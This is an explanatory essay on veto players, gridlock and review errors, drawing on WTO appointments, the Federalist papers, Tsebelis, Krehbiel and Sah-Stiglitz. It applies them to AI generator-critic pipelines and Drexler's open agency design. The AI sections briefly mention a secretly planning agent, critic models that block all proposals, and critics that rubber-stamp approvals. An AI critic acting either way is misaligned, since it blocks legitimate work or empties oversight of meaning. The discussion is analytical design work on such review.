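# Gridlock and Vetocracy as the Cost of Opposed Interests

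## Vetoes, the status quo and two ways review can fail

A veto is the power to stop a decision that others want to take. People who write constitutions, treaties and company rules grant vetoes so that no single group can act alone. In return, they accept delay and sometimes an organisation that cannot act at all. Political scientists have long studied this tradeoff. Engineers now face it too, because some AI systems have one model propose an action and another decide whether to allow it.

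The World Trade Organization (WTO), through which governments agree trade rules and settle disputes about them, is a clear example. A government that loses before a WTO panel may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal whose seven seats are all empty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 member governments, proposed that the WTO start choosing people to fill them. This was the group's 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's summary of the meeting, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States did not support it, and the seats stayed empty because the WTO takes such decisions by consensus, which allows a single member to block them.

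The United States objects that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The US Trade Representative's office added in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that the proposal does not address these complaints and would bring back the conditions that caused them. Colombia's group replies that reform talks do not justify leaving the Appellate Body empty, and that members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise.

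The Trump administration blocked replacements for retiring members of the Appellate Body, and the Biden administration did not reverse course, as Howse recounts in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. The tribunal emptied as its members left, though nobody at these meetings ever voted to abolish appeals. According to the European Union's *Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, WTO members have had no guaranteed access to binding, two-tier dispute settlement since 11 December 2019. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing it, because a panel ruling does not take effect until the appeal ends and there is nobody to hear the appeal. In February 2026 the United States appealed a panel ruling on some of its own tax credits to the body it was keeping empty, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps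 non-functional*.

### The basic terms

The **status quo** is what stays in force, or what happens, if no proposal wins approval. Things can change even when no proposal passes, as the WTO case shows. The political scientist George Tsebelis concedes in *Veto Players* (2002) that "default outcome" would be more exact, but he keeps the familiar phrase because the two usually coincide. People choose the default when they write the rules, and it can be approval as well as rejection. One member can block an appointment at the WTO meeting because filling a seat requires consensus. The same meeting adopts panel reports by "negative consensus": an unappealed report takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so one supporter is enough for it to pass.

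A **veto player**, in Tsebelis's term, is an actor who must agree before the status quo can change. Veto players can be created by a constitution, like the US president, House and Senate, or by politics, like the parties in a coalition government. Each may be one person or a body with its own rules for deciding. Who counts as a veto player depends on the decision. Hungary held up a €90 billion European Union loan for Ukraine for two months, until it lifted its veto in April 2026. It could do so because the last regulation in the package amended the EU budget, which requires unanimity (Liboreiro 2026). Hungary could not have blocked the loan alone if the EU had been deciding by majority.

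A **veto point** is a stage in a procedure at which someone can stop a proposal. A bill that must pass a committee, a full chamber and then a second chamber faces at least three. The distinction between veto points and veto players matters because one player may control several points, and a point may make no difference if whoever controls it wants what everyone else wants. Tsebelis therefore considers how far apart the players' preferences are as well as how many players there are. He calls the set of changes that all of them would accept the winset.

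**Gridlock** is the failure to change the status quo even though most participants would prefer some available change. Studies measure it in different ways. The number of failed bills is a poor measure on its own, because a legislature should reject proposals that few people want. Francis Fukuyama uses the term "vetocracy" for cases where gridlock becomes a government's normal condition because too many actors can block its decisions.

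### Madison's premise and its price

The Americans who drafted the Constitution of 1787 had tried government by unanimous consent. In February 1781 Congress, which had no power to tax, asked the states to let it collect a five per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. Under the Articles of Confederation, which came into force a few weeks later, the request became an amendment that all thirteen states had to ratify. By the autumn of 1782 twelve had ratified it, according to *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024), published by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC). Rhode Island refused. CSAC's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) reports that some people there feared the duty would make Congress independent of the states, and that others did not want to pay the federal debt at face value when speculators had bought much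 of it cheaply. In December Virginia withdrew its consent, and the amendment failed.

James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both sat on the committee that drafted a second attempt at an import duty. The version of April 1783 conceded that the duty would lapse after twenty-five years and that the states would appoint the collectors. But nothing would take effect until every state agreed, as CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) shows. Rhode Island dropped its opposition in 1786. New York had approved on terms that Congress twice asked it to reconsider, and on 15 February 1787 its Assembly refused to change them. Six days later, according to CSAC's *N.Y. Chronology* (2023), Congress called for the convention that wrote a new constitution.

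Hamilton drew the lesson in *The Federalist 22* (1787), one of the newspaper essays that he, Madison and John Jay wrote to win support for the new constitution. Delaware and Rhode Island, about a sixtieth of the Union by his reckoning, had several times brought Congress to a halt. He argued that people feel safe under a rule that demands wide agreement because nothing improper is likely to pass, but "we forget how much good may be prevented". He added that when business cannot wait, the majority has to accept the minority's terms to get anything done, so the minority can use a veto meant only for defence to steer policy.

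The new constitution multiplied checks, on a theory that Madison set out in *The Federalist 51* (1788). Because he did not count on officeholders to be virtuous, he proposed "supplying by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives". Each branch of government should have the means to resist the others, and its members should have personal reasons to do so. Each branch therefore needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the other branches and should not depend on those branches for their pay. If those conditions hold, a president who defends the powers of the office out of ambition also protects the public from an overreaching Congress.

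The theory's defenders admitted its drawbacks. *The Federalist 62* (1788), on the Senate, grants that requiring a second chamber's consent may sometimes do harm as well as good. Hamilton, defending the president's veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788), agreed that a power to prevent bad laws is also a power to prevent good ones, but he was willing to lose "a few good laws" to prevent a number of bad ones. He worried more that presidents would be too timid to use the veto, since the British king, with far more influence than any president would have, had not refused a bill in a very long time. Madison had similar doubts about an absolute veto, which he thought might not be used firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might be abused on extraordinary ones.

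Hamilton's two essays seem inconsistent, since one complains about what blocking prevents and the other treats that loss as minor. One reason for the difference is that two-thirds of each house could overrule the president, while no majority could overrule Rhode Island. The other is that the status quo differed. In 1787 Hamilton was writing about a government that could not pay its debts, and every month without a decision made matters worse. In the essay on the veto, he was writing about legislatures that changed their laws too often, where keeping things as they were seemed a benefit in itself. For the same reason, Tsebelis declines to call blocking change good or bad in general. A system that is hard to change protects civil rights where they are already secure, but it would have protected injustice under the French *ancien régime*, or in South Africa when a small minority controlled the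 government.

### Two errors

Any reviewer who can say yes or no to a proposal can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The reviewer passes it | The reviewer stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal** (better than the status quo) | Correct approval: the improvement takes effect | **False rejection**: the status quo continues and the improvement is lost or delayed |
| **Bad proposal** (worse than the status quo) | **False acceptance**: the harm takes effect | Correct rejection: the status quo continues and the harm is averted |

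The status quo continues in both cells on the right, so correct and false rejections can look alike from outside. A false acceptance tends to leave evidence, such as a collapsed bridge or a law that doesn't work as intended, but the people who would have gained from a falsely rejected proposal may never learn of it. The harm from a false rejection depends on what continues. Rejecting a sound plan to repaint a bridge does little harm, but rejecting a sound plan to repair a cracked one may lead to deaths, although the reviewer leaves the bridge as it was in both cases.

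Invented figures can illustrate Hamilton's wager. Suppose that 100 proposals arrive, 80 good and 20 bad, and that a careful but imperfect reviewer stops 15 of the bad ones and 20 of the good. Compared with having no review, the community avoids 15 harms and loses 20 benefits. If a bad proposal does about as much harm as a good one does good, the community would be better off without the reviewer. Review is worth having only if a bad proposal does over a third more harm than a good one does good. This calculation leaves out the time that reviewing takes. It also leaves out any harm done by change itself, which weighed heavily with Hamilton and strengthens the case for stopping proposals.

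A reviewer can avoid one kind of error entirely by ignoring the other. Rejecting all 100 proposals prevents any false acceptance but produces 80 false rejections. A reviewer who approves all 100 makes no false rejections but lets through 20 bad proposals. This second reviewer is **rubber-stamping**, which means giving approval that no longer depends on the merits of what is under review. Rubber-stamping is different from a single false acceptance and harder to notice, because most of the approvals will be right, as 80 of the 100 are here. Blanket refusal ignores the merits too. A reviewer's approval rate is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the review unless one also knows how many proposals deserved to pass.

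The table depends on somebody being able to tell a good proposal from a bad one, and in politics people often disagree about which is which. Colombia and its partners see the American objection as a false rejection, repeated 102 times, while the United States sees it as a correct one. A computer program is sometimes easier to judge because it either passes a given test or fails. In those cases, one can count a reviewer's errors against a standard that belongs to neither side.

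### A pipeline with a critic

Software developers now build this kind of review with large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write, plan and code. In a simple pipeline, a **generator** proposes a plan or an answer, a **critic** judges it, and an executor carries out what the critic approves. When the critic rejects a proposal, the generator revises and resubmits it, usually after receiving the critic's objections. Developers can assign the roles to different models or to one model with different instructions for each role.

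Suppose the task is to fix a fault in a payroll program. The generator writes a change to the code. The critic reads it, perhaps runs some tests, and either approves it or lists what is wrong. If the critic approves the change, the executor installs it. The critic is a veto player, its review is a veto point, and the status quo is the payroll program with the fault still in it. If the critic objects to every version, people continue to be paid incorrectly, but if it approves every version, it will eventually let in a fault worse than the original. The developer must also decide what happens if the two models still haven't agreed when the time or money runs out, such as leaving the code alone, installing the last version or calling a person. That choice becomes the default outcome in Tsebelis's sense.

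One source of this separation of roles is the "open agency" model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler proposed dividing the work among separate roles, whereas much writing on AI safety had imagined a single powerful agent that forms its own goals, makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and acts on them. In his model, people supply a goal as a prompt, and various generative models propose different plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one. Other agents then carry it out in small steps, within budgets and schedules, while separate monitoring guides revisions. Because the plans have to pass between components, others can inspect them, and a plan with a poor explanation is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler stresses that the model describes roles and relationships but leaves open which systems fill them, so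 one very capable AI system could in principle fill every role. A later post, *Role Architectures*, names the roles as proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting and updating plans, and argues that making a model behave acceptably in one bounded role is much easier than making it behave well in all circumstances.

The critics in Drexler's design have an easier job than the critic in the payroll example. They choose among many plans, and the design assumes that the system will discard most of them. Rejecting a good plan does little harm when another good one is available. A pipeline that sends a single proposal to a single critic for a yes or a no has no other plan to choose, so each rejection leaves the status quo in place for at least another round.

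Madison's officeholders check one another because each has an office to defend and a career that depends on it, and none owes the post to the others. A critic model has no office to defend. How often it objects depends on its training and instructions, and the same developer commonly sets the instructions for both the generator and the critic. A critic told to look hard for faults may find them in sound work, and one told to be constructive may drop a valid objection as soon as the generator argues back. Drexler's answer is to use diverse and independent evaluators. This substitutes for rival interests, but it does not settle how readily each evaluator should object or what should happen when an objection stands. Developers still need a way to keep a critic that may always object from causing paralysis or giving empty approval.

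## How adding veto players narrows the possible changes

Political scientists used to compare presidential systems with parliamentary ones, single-chamber legislatures with two-chamber ones, and two-party systems with multiparty ones. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, objected that real countries combine several of these features, and that pairwise comparison cannot show how they work together. He instead compared all governments by how far the status quo can move, which he argued depends on the number of veto players, the distance between them, and how united each one is internally.

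Tsebelis represents policies as points in a space. Each player has an ideal point, the policy that player likes best, and prefers policies nearer to it. A policy is in the winset if it lies nearer to every veto player's ideal point than the status quo does. A new veto player adds another condition, so the winset can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow.

### Four players on a line

The simplest space is a line. Suppose the status quo is at 10 and the only veto player has an ideal point at 2. That player is 8 units from the status quo and so accepts anything within 8 units of 2, from −6 to 10. (The player is indifferent at the two ends, and indifferent players are assumed to agree.) A player at 5 accepts anything from 0 to 10, a player at 8 anything from 6 to 10, and a player at 9 anything from 8 to 10.

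| Ideal points of the veto players | Status quo | Policies that all of them accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | −6 to 10 |
| 2, 5 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 10 | 6 to 10 |
| 2, 5, 8, 9 | 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 6 | none except 6 itself |

In the last row, the player at 2 wants a lower figure and the player at 8 wants a higher one, so nothing can replace 6. Nor can anything replace any other status quo from 2 to 8. The positions that cannot be replaced are called the **core**. When the options lie on a line and every player must agree, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest.

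The distance between players therefore matters as well as their number. With players at 2 and 5, the winset of a status quo at 10 runs from 0 to 10. If the second player moves from 5 to 8, the winset shrinks to the range from 6 to 10, although there are still two players. Tsebelis shows more generally that the winset never grows when one player moves directly away from another.

The position of the status quo matters just as much. If it were at 30, the four players in the table would all accept anything from −12 to 30. People who disagree can still pass a large reform when none of them would choose the existing policy. The same coalition may therefore be able to reform pensions but not religious schooling. A Danish Liberal leader, quoted by Tsebelis in a note to *Decision Making in Political Systems*, said of coalition with a party of very different principles, "We could stop everything we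 did not like." When the two parties could not compromise, the government had to avoid legislating.

People who write rules can make agreement easier by choosing a default that nobody wants, which in Tsebelis's terms is a status quo far from every veto player. Some American states, for example, shut down their government if the legislature misses the budget deadline. The Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns* describes research which found that late budgets in those states are no more likely under divided government than under one-party control. The researchers suspect that lawmakers fear voters' anger at a shutdown.

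Tsebelis uses the size of the winset, the set of policies that can beat the status quo, to measure how much a political system can change. When the winset is small, it is less likely to contain a policy that also meets outside constraints. The available changes will also be small, and players may decide that they are not worth the trouble of passing a law. A small winset rules out large changes, but players may not make large changes even when the winset is large.

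### Veto players who make no difference

Once players at 2 and 8 hold vetoes, the player at 5 is redundant. Without that player, the winset would still be 6 to 10. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Under his absorption rule, a new veto player whose ideal point lies inside the existing core changes nothing, wherever the status quo is.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives a short proof for any number of dimensions. On a line, a player prefers a proposal to the status quo if and only if the player's ideal point is on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If the players at 2 and 8 both prefer the proposal, they are both on that side. Everything between them is too, so the player at 5 must also prefer the proposal.

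Adding a veto player at 9 extends the core from 2 to 8 to 2 to 9, and adding one at 1 would extend it down to 1. With the status quo at 10, the veto of the player at 1 would have no effect, because that player accepts everything from −8 to 10. The veto would matter if the status quo were at 1.5, because the other players could agree to raise it but the player at 1 would want to lower it.

Because some veto players absorb others, counting the vetoes in a constitution can be misleading. Tsebelis first lists the institutions whose consent the constitution requires. If an institution has a stable majority, he replaces it with the parties in that majority. He then removes any players that the others absorb. A second chamber controlled by the governing parties is a veto point, but it may not add a veto player.

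In France, the president can refuse to sign a government ordinance but cannot veto a law that parliament passes. When the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp, the choice between ordinance and law hardly matters, because the president's power to refuse adds little constraint. When President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority then introduced the same measures as bills.

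### Players that are groups

Many veto players are parties or chambers whose members disagree. Suppose the three people at 2, 5 and 8 form a single collective veto player, a committee that decides by majority vote. A proposal now needs only two of them. With the status quo at 10, the committee can adopt anything from 0 to 10, whereas under unanimity it could adopt only 6 to 10. A status quo at 6, which could not change under unanimity, can now move down as far as 4.

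Tsebelis points to the European Community, whose governments had customarily made all important decisions unanimously. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, which requires more than half the votes but less than all of them. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the governments completed the single market within five years. The case fits the theory, although governments that signed a treaty to build a single market were presumably also more willing to vote for one.

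Group decisions become less predictable when they involve more than one policy dimension. Suppose three legislators must set both a defence budget and a social security budget. Each accepts any combination inside a circle centred on their ideal point and passing through the status quo. Unless the three ideal points lie on a straight line, two of the legislators can always agree on a replacement for the status quo, wherever it is.

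Tsebelis puts bounds on this disorder using the yolk, a concept from the mathematics of voting. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing a group so that neither side alone has a majority. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is a distance *d* from the status quo, every policy that can beat the status quo by majority vote lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A united group has a small yolk and behaves much like one person, while a divided group has a larger yolk, so there may be more policies that some majority would accept. This leads to his third claim, that internally cohesive veto players make the status quo harder to change.

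Tsebelis applies this to Bill Clinton's health plan. If existing policy lay inside the triangle formed by the positions of the president, the House and the Senate, no change could have passed if each chamber were one person, but small changes were possible because the chambers are groups. Tsebelis uses this to explain why Congress rejected the ambitious plan and later passed modest measures.

When a group needs more than a simple majority, cohesion has the opposite effect and makes the status quo easier to change. If five members hold positions at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and need four votes to act, they cannot change a status quo between 3 and 7, because a move in either direction would lose at least two votes. If their positions were 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, they would be unable to change only a status quo between 4.5 and 5.5.

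Absences can raise the share of voters needed to pass a change, even when the rules stay the same. Certain amendments in the European Parliament need a majority of all members, not just those present. When a third of the members are away, an amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of those present, and when half are away, it needs all of them. The Parliament's leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays and campaigning against absenteeism.

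### The advantage of proposing

The winset shows which changes could pass, but which one does pass also depends on who makes the proposal. In the earlier example, the players are at 2, 5 and 8 and the status quo is at 10. If the player at 2 could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer 6, the lowest figure the player at 8 will accept, which leaves that player no better off than at 10. If the player at 8 made the offer instead, it would offer 8, and the others would agree because they prefer 8 to 10. A veto protects its holder against anything worse than the status quo, but the proposer can keep most of the gain from a change.

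When the player at 9 is added, the possible offers range from 8 to 9 instead of from 6 to 8. Tsebelis concludes that proposing matters less as the winset shrinks, and not at all when nothing can pass. He traces the contrast between proposing and blocking to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the plebs would not have an equal share in government as long as they had only a veto and others held executive power.

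On this view the usual names for political systems are misleading. In a presidential system the legislature has the proposer's advantage, because it writes the bill and the president accepts or refuses it. In a parliamentary system the government writes the bill, and parliament seldom changes it much. When Clinton's health plan reached the committees of Congress, for example, they considered so many contradictory changes that its supporters gave it up. Scholars still dispute how much control particular presidents have over the agenda.

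Hamilton made the opposite complaint, that a minority with a veto could dictate terms when a decision could not wait. A take-it-or-leave-it offer ends the bargaining, so neither side gains by being patient. Tsebelis leaves impatience out of his general theory but acknowledges that it matters. The British House of Lords can only delay most bills, but it has killed some by delaying them until an election.

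### What many vetoes preserve

Tsebelis expects governments with many veto players to continue their existing budget policies, whereas some economists have argued that such governments run larger deficits because each player demands a share of the budget. He cites Robert Franzese's study of advanced industrial countries, in which those with many veto players kept to their existing pattern. Italy had high debt and went on running high deficits, while Switzerland had low debt and kept its deficits low. Single-party governments could change course in either direction.

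The theory does not imply that stability is bad in itself. Investors may welcome a political system that cannot easily change the rules, and Tsebelis notes that Witold Henisz found higher growth and investment under such systems. A country may also want stability in one field and quick decisions in another. The United States, for example, leaves monetary policy to an independent agency, which can act without the agreement of the president, the House and the Senate.

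### Krehbiel's pivotal senators

Counting only those three American veto players leaves out the special majorities that Congress sometimes needs. A senator can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote, and stopping a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds, or 67 senators if all of them vote. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the decisive legislator is therefore the one whose vote ends the filibuster or overrides the veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority.

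Lecture slides from the University of Georgia set out the order of moves in his model. The median legislator proposes a bill. The filibuster pivot then decides whether it can come to a vote, the president signs or vetoes it, and the veto pivot decides whether Congress can override a veto.

Suppose the 100 senators line up from left to right, with the president to the left of the 34th senator and the status quo somewhere between the 34th and the 60th. This example leaves out the House for simplicity.

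- A bill that moves policy to the right will meet a veto. To override it, supporters need 67 votes, and counting 67 from the right-hand end brings them to the 34th senator. That senator is already to the left of the status quo and refuses.
- A bill that moves policy to the left will meet a filibuster. To end it, supporters need 60 votes, and counting from the left-hand end brings them to the 60th senator. That senator is to the right of the status quo and also refuses.

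Policies between the 34th and 60th senators are stuck. This range is the **gridlock interval**, the counterpart in Krehbiel's model of Tsebelis's core. Party labels play no part in the argument. A president's party with 55 seats still needs five votes from the other side to end a filibuster. If it lost its majority but the 34th and 60th senators held the same views as before, the same policies would be stuck. But a new president on the far right would shift the interval to the range between the 41st and 67th senators. Policies between the 34th and 41st could then move, while those between the 60th and 67th would become stuck. Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, therefore expects gridlock whether or not one party controls both branches.

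In the model, how far policy can move also depends on where the status quo lies. If each senator's position is his or her place in the line and the status quo is at 62, the 60th senator will accept nothing lower than 58, so policy can move only slightly. If the status quo is at 75, the 60th senator will accept anything down to 45, so the median legislator can bring policy to the middle. The same point appears in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, which say that moderate policies are hard to move and that policy often moves a long way when it does change. Their example of gridlock is family leave. The status quo lay between the median legislator and the veto pivot, and the president, who was further out on the same side, would have vetoed any bill that the median legislator might have liked.

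Filibusters have stopped bills that the majority party supported. *Revolving Gridlock*, a study of American policy from Carter to Clinton, describes how conservative senators filibustered a minimum wage increase until the Democratic leadership dropped it for the year. The filibuster may not have been the only obstacle, since the House did not pass its version either, and with elections near, many legislators were reluctant to offend either the unions or the business lobbies.

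Some bills can pass the Senate without 60 votes. In 2017 Republican leaders brought health care and tax bills to the Senate under budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* recounts that some Republicans then had to choose between voting for bills they had publicly denounced and voting against bills they had promised to support. Members of a majority may have reason to keep the filibuster, because it lets them avoid such choices.

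Tests of the theory have given mixed results. If Krehbiel is right, Congress should pass fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wide. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, acknowledge that earlier research had not found strong support for this. They suggest that researchers had been counting the wrong laws. Krehbiel's model ranks legislators by ideology, but many landmark laws, such as those on disaster relief or the reorganisation of departments, do not divide left from right. When they separated ideological laws from the rest, a wider interval went with fewer ideological laws, as the theory predicts, but more non-ideological ones.

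The separation makes sense, because the theory applies only to laws that can be placed on the line. But Gray and Jenkins made it after broader tests had given disappointing results, and it depends on someone judging which laws are ideological. The increase in other laws suggests that when members of Congress cannot settle their main disputes, they may turn to matters on which they can agree. The importance of the pivots has also varied over time. The 60-vote rule dates from 1975, and before the 1970s Senate custom discouraged filibusters, so they explain little about what Congress passed in that earlier period.

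### Ganghof's objections

Tsebelis and Krehbiel both reason from what the players want, so anyone who tests their theories must first establish who the players are and what they prefer. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, argues that researchers often do neither convincingly. He accepts as common sense the basic idea that people who can block a policy that harms them will usually do so. For that reason, researchers can make a story about vetoes fit almost any outcome after the event.

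One of Ganghof's examples is British pension reform. A single-party government made concessions on its original plan, though it should have been able to pass the plan unchanged. The political scientist Giuliano Bonoli explained this by treating parts of the British executive as separate players. Ganghof replies that ministers may instead have learned more about what they stood to lose from the reform. If a researcher can divide a government into several players whenever it compromises, no compromise can count against the theory.

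Tsebelis expects that courts usually won't narrow the possible changes further, because politicians appoint judges whose views they know. Ganghof answers that judges and politicians can share an aim and still want different policies. In Germany, where the Constitutional Court became a crucial veto player in tax policy, judges and politicians both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But parties weigh that principle against budgets and elections and almost always end up favouring some unequal treatment, while the court looks for what it can defend in law.

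Preferences are even harder to identify. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, many other countries followed, and Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that those with a single veto player cut theirs by more. Tsebelis counted this as support for his theory. He observed that the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to Margaret Thatcher's, although they did not in principle favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof asks why left-wing governments wanted such cuts at all. The American reform probably changed finance ministers' beliefs about the effects of tax rates. But if so, it may also have changed the beliefs of other veto players in the same countries, and their number would no longer matter. Australia in fact had a second veto player, since its Senate can reject tax bills.

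Ganghof also re-examines Tsebelis's own study of European labour law, in which the most ideologically diverse governments passed on average about one significant law fewer than single-party governments. If four exceptional governments are excluded, three of which had been in office for a very long time, the relationship is no longer statistically significant. The study relied on experts' rough placements of parties on a general left-right scale, and these placements did not change over time. Ganghof thinks that if the result had gone the other way, people would have blamed the scale and kept the theory. He therefore doubts that the test could count for or against the theory, and prefers to call Tsebelis's work a coherent framework.

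Tsebelis had already answered some of these points in 2000. He agreed that a court which interprets the constitution is another veto player, at least in fields where it does so often. Critics had asked why a coalition party should count if the government can win votes without it. He replied that partners cannot casually ignore one another, but conceded that a party may sometimes let a policy pass to avoid a crisis, and is then not a veto player on that matter. He proposed predicting the average over all possible positions of the status quo when nobody can locate it in advance. These answers are reasonable, but the first two leave more to the researcher's judgement, which is what worries Ganghof.

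Ganghof's most constructive suggestion is to relax the assumption that players will accept any improvement, however small. An opposition party may block a bill that it prefers to the status quo, because voters would give the government the credit. He measures a party's willingness to compromise with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that the party will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one. Parties that gain from being in government may have a ratio above one and accept small losses, while opposition parties may have a ratio below one.

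On the line, with players at 2 and 8 and the status quo at 10, a ratio of one allows the players to agree on any policy from 6 to 10. If both players instead have a ratio of 0.5, the player at 2 will accept nothing above 6, and the player at 8 will accept nothing below 7. The status quo then stays at 10, although both players would be better off at 7.

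## How a chain of approvals multiplies error

The players in Tsebelis's theory block a change because they prefer the status quo. But a proposal can also fail when everybody wants the same thing, because each person who has to approve it may misjudge it or put it aside. Even if each person seldom does this, a longer series of approvals makes it more likely that someone will.

### Seventy clearances in Oakland

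In the 1960s the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, tried to create jobs for unemployed people in Oakland, California, by paying for public works and lending to businesses. It needed approvals from many participants, who then had to keep their agreements. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied the programme in *Implementation* (1973). According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later review of the book, they traced the main difficulty to "the complexity of joint action".

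By one count, the programme needed about 70 clearances. If each independently has a 99% chance of being granted, the chance of obtaining all 70 is 0.99 to the power of 70, or 49.5%. That chance falls quickly if each clearance is even slightly less likely.

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of obtaining all 70 | Number of clearances that brings the chance below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5% | 69 |
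| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 4 |

By this calculation, it is surprising that any federal programme succeeds. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the calculation leaves out what a programme's sponsors do to win approval, such as asking again after a refusal. If each request for a clearance has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting that clearance within two attempts is 99%. The programme's overall chance then rises from 0.06% to 49.5%, and allowing a third attempt at each clearance would raise it to 93%.

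Sponsors can also bundle clearances. If they combine the 70 into ten packages, each with the same 90% chance of passing as a single clearance, the overall chance of approval is 35%. They can approach influential agencies early, so that they already have support when they ask the others to join, or they can bargain away parts of the programme that need separate consent.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original calculation and concluded that the calculation fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes. It is therefore better read as a warning about how small risks compound than as an estimate of how often programmes fail.

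Bowen's tactics also work for bad programmes, because a sponsor who keeps asking will eventually find a lenient official or catch a careful one on a bad day. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) follows good and bad proposals separately, which is necessary to see what is gained and lost.

### Second hurdles and second chances

The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model all want good proposals to pass and bad ones to fail, but they make mistakes. Each reviewer answers only yes or no. All reviewers have the same probability *p* of approving a given kind of proposal, and *p* is higher for good proposals than for bad ones.

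In what Sah and Stiglitz call a **hierarchy**, a proposal goes to the next reviewer only if the last one approved it, and it passes only if all of them approve. If *n* reviewers make independent errors and each approves the proposal with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*ⁿ. In a **polyarchy**, a rejected proposal can go to another reviewer, and one approval is enough. It fails only if all *n* reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

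Suppose that each reviewer passes 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Two in series (both must approve) | 81% | 9% |
| Five in series | 59% | 0.2% |
| Two in parallel (either may approve) | 99% | 51% |
| Five in parallel | over 99.9% | 83% |

Five reviewers in series approve almost no bad proposals, but they also block about two in five good ones, even though each reviewer approves nine in ten good proposals. Asking one reviewer twice has the same effect as using two in parallel, if the reviewer judges afresh each time. An AI generator that keeps resubmitting its work to a critic may also benefit from this.

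Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, describes the choice as between giving a proposal a second chance and putting a second hurdle in its way. In the earlier example of 80 good and 20 bad proposals, if each good one that passes counts as a gain of 1 and each bad one as a loss of 1, a single reviewer produces a net gain of 66. A second hurdle lowers that to 63, while a second chance raises it to 69. If each bad proposal that passes counts as a loss of 10 instead, the single reviewer's net gain is only 12. A second hurdle raises it to 47, while a second chance turns it into a net loss of 23.

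The two arrangements give different results only when the reviewers disagree. With these figures, they will disagree on an average of 14.4 good proposals and 8.4 bad ones. Passing every disputed proposal is better if a bad proposal does less than 1.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. Above that ratio, it is better to stop them all.

Sah suspects that hierarchies are especially hard on unfamiliar ideas, because reviewers have no past cases to judge them against. Almost all the major office equipment companies except Xerox failed to see a market for photocopying. The *Journal of Political Economy* and another journal rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial derivatives, which became a landmark after the *Journal of Political Economy* eventually accepted it. These examples are hand-picked, and nobody keeps a comparable list of bad ideas that found a second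 publisher or investor. Sah adds that, in the longer term, inventors may stop working on unusual ideas if they expect a refusal, a harm that would be hard to observe.

The table also assumes that reviewers apply the same standard in both structures. In Sah's account, a reviewer in a polyarchy should usually be stricter, because nobody will check an approval and because other reviewers have already rejected some of the proposals. A reviewer in a hierarchy can be more lenient. If reviewers adjust in this way, a chain will stop fewer good proposals than the table shows and let through more bad ones.

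### Requiring most approvals

A committee can require more than one approval but fewer than all. If four of five reviewers must approve, and their errors are independent, 92% of good proposals and 3% of bad ones pass. Both rates are better than a single reviewer's, whereas the chain of five passes fewer bad proposals but rejects many more good ones. If three approvals are enough, 99% of good proposals and 16% of bad ones pass.

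Sah sets the threshold at the smallest number of approvals that makes a proposal worth accepting on average. The 100 proposals start with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of being good. Each approval multiplies those odds by three, because reviewers approve good proposals three times as often as bad ones. Each objection divides them by seven, because reviewers reject 70% of bad proposals and only 10% of good ones. Three approvals and two objections leave odds of about 2.2 to 1, which is enough if a bad proposal does as much harm as a good one does good. If it does ten times as much harm, the odds must be better than 10 to 1, so the threshold rises to four approvals, which with one objection give odds of 46 to 1. A unanimity rule would reject that proposal.

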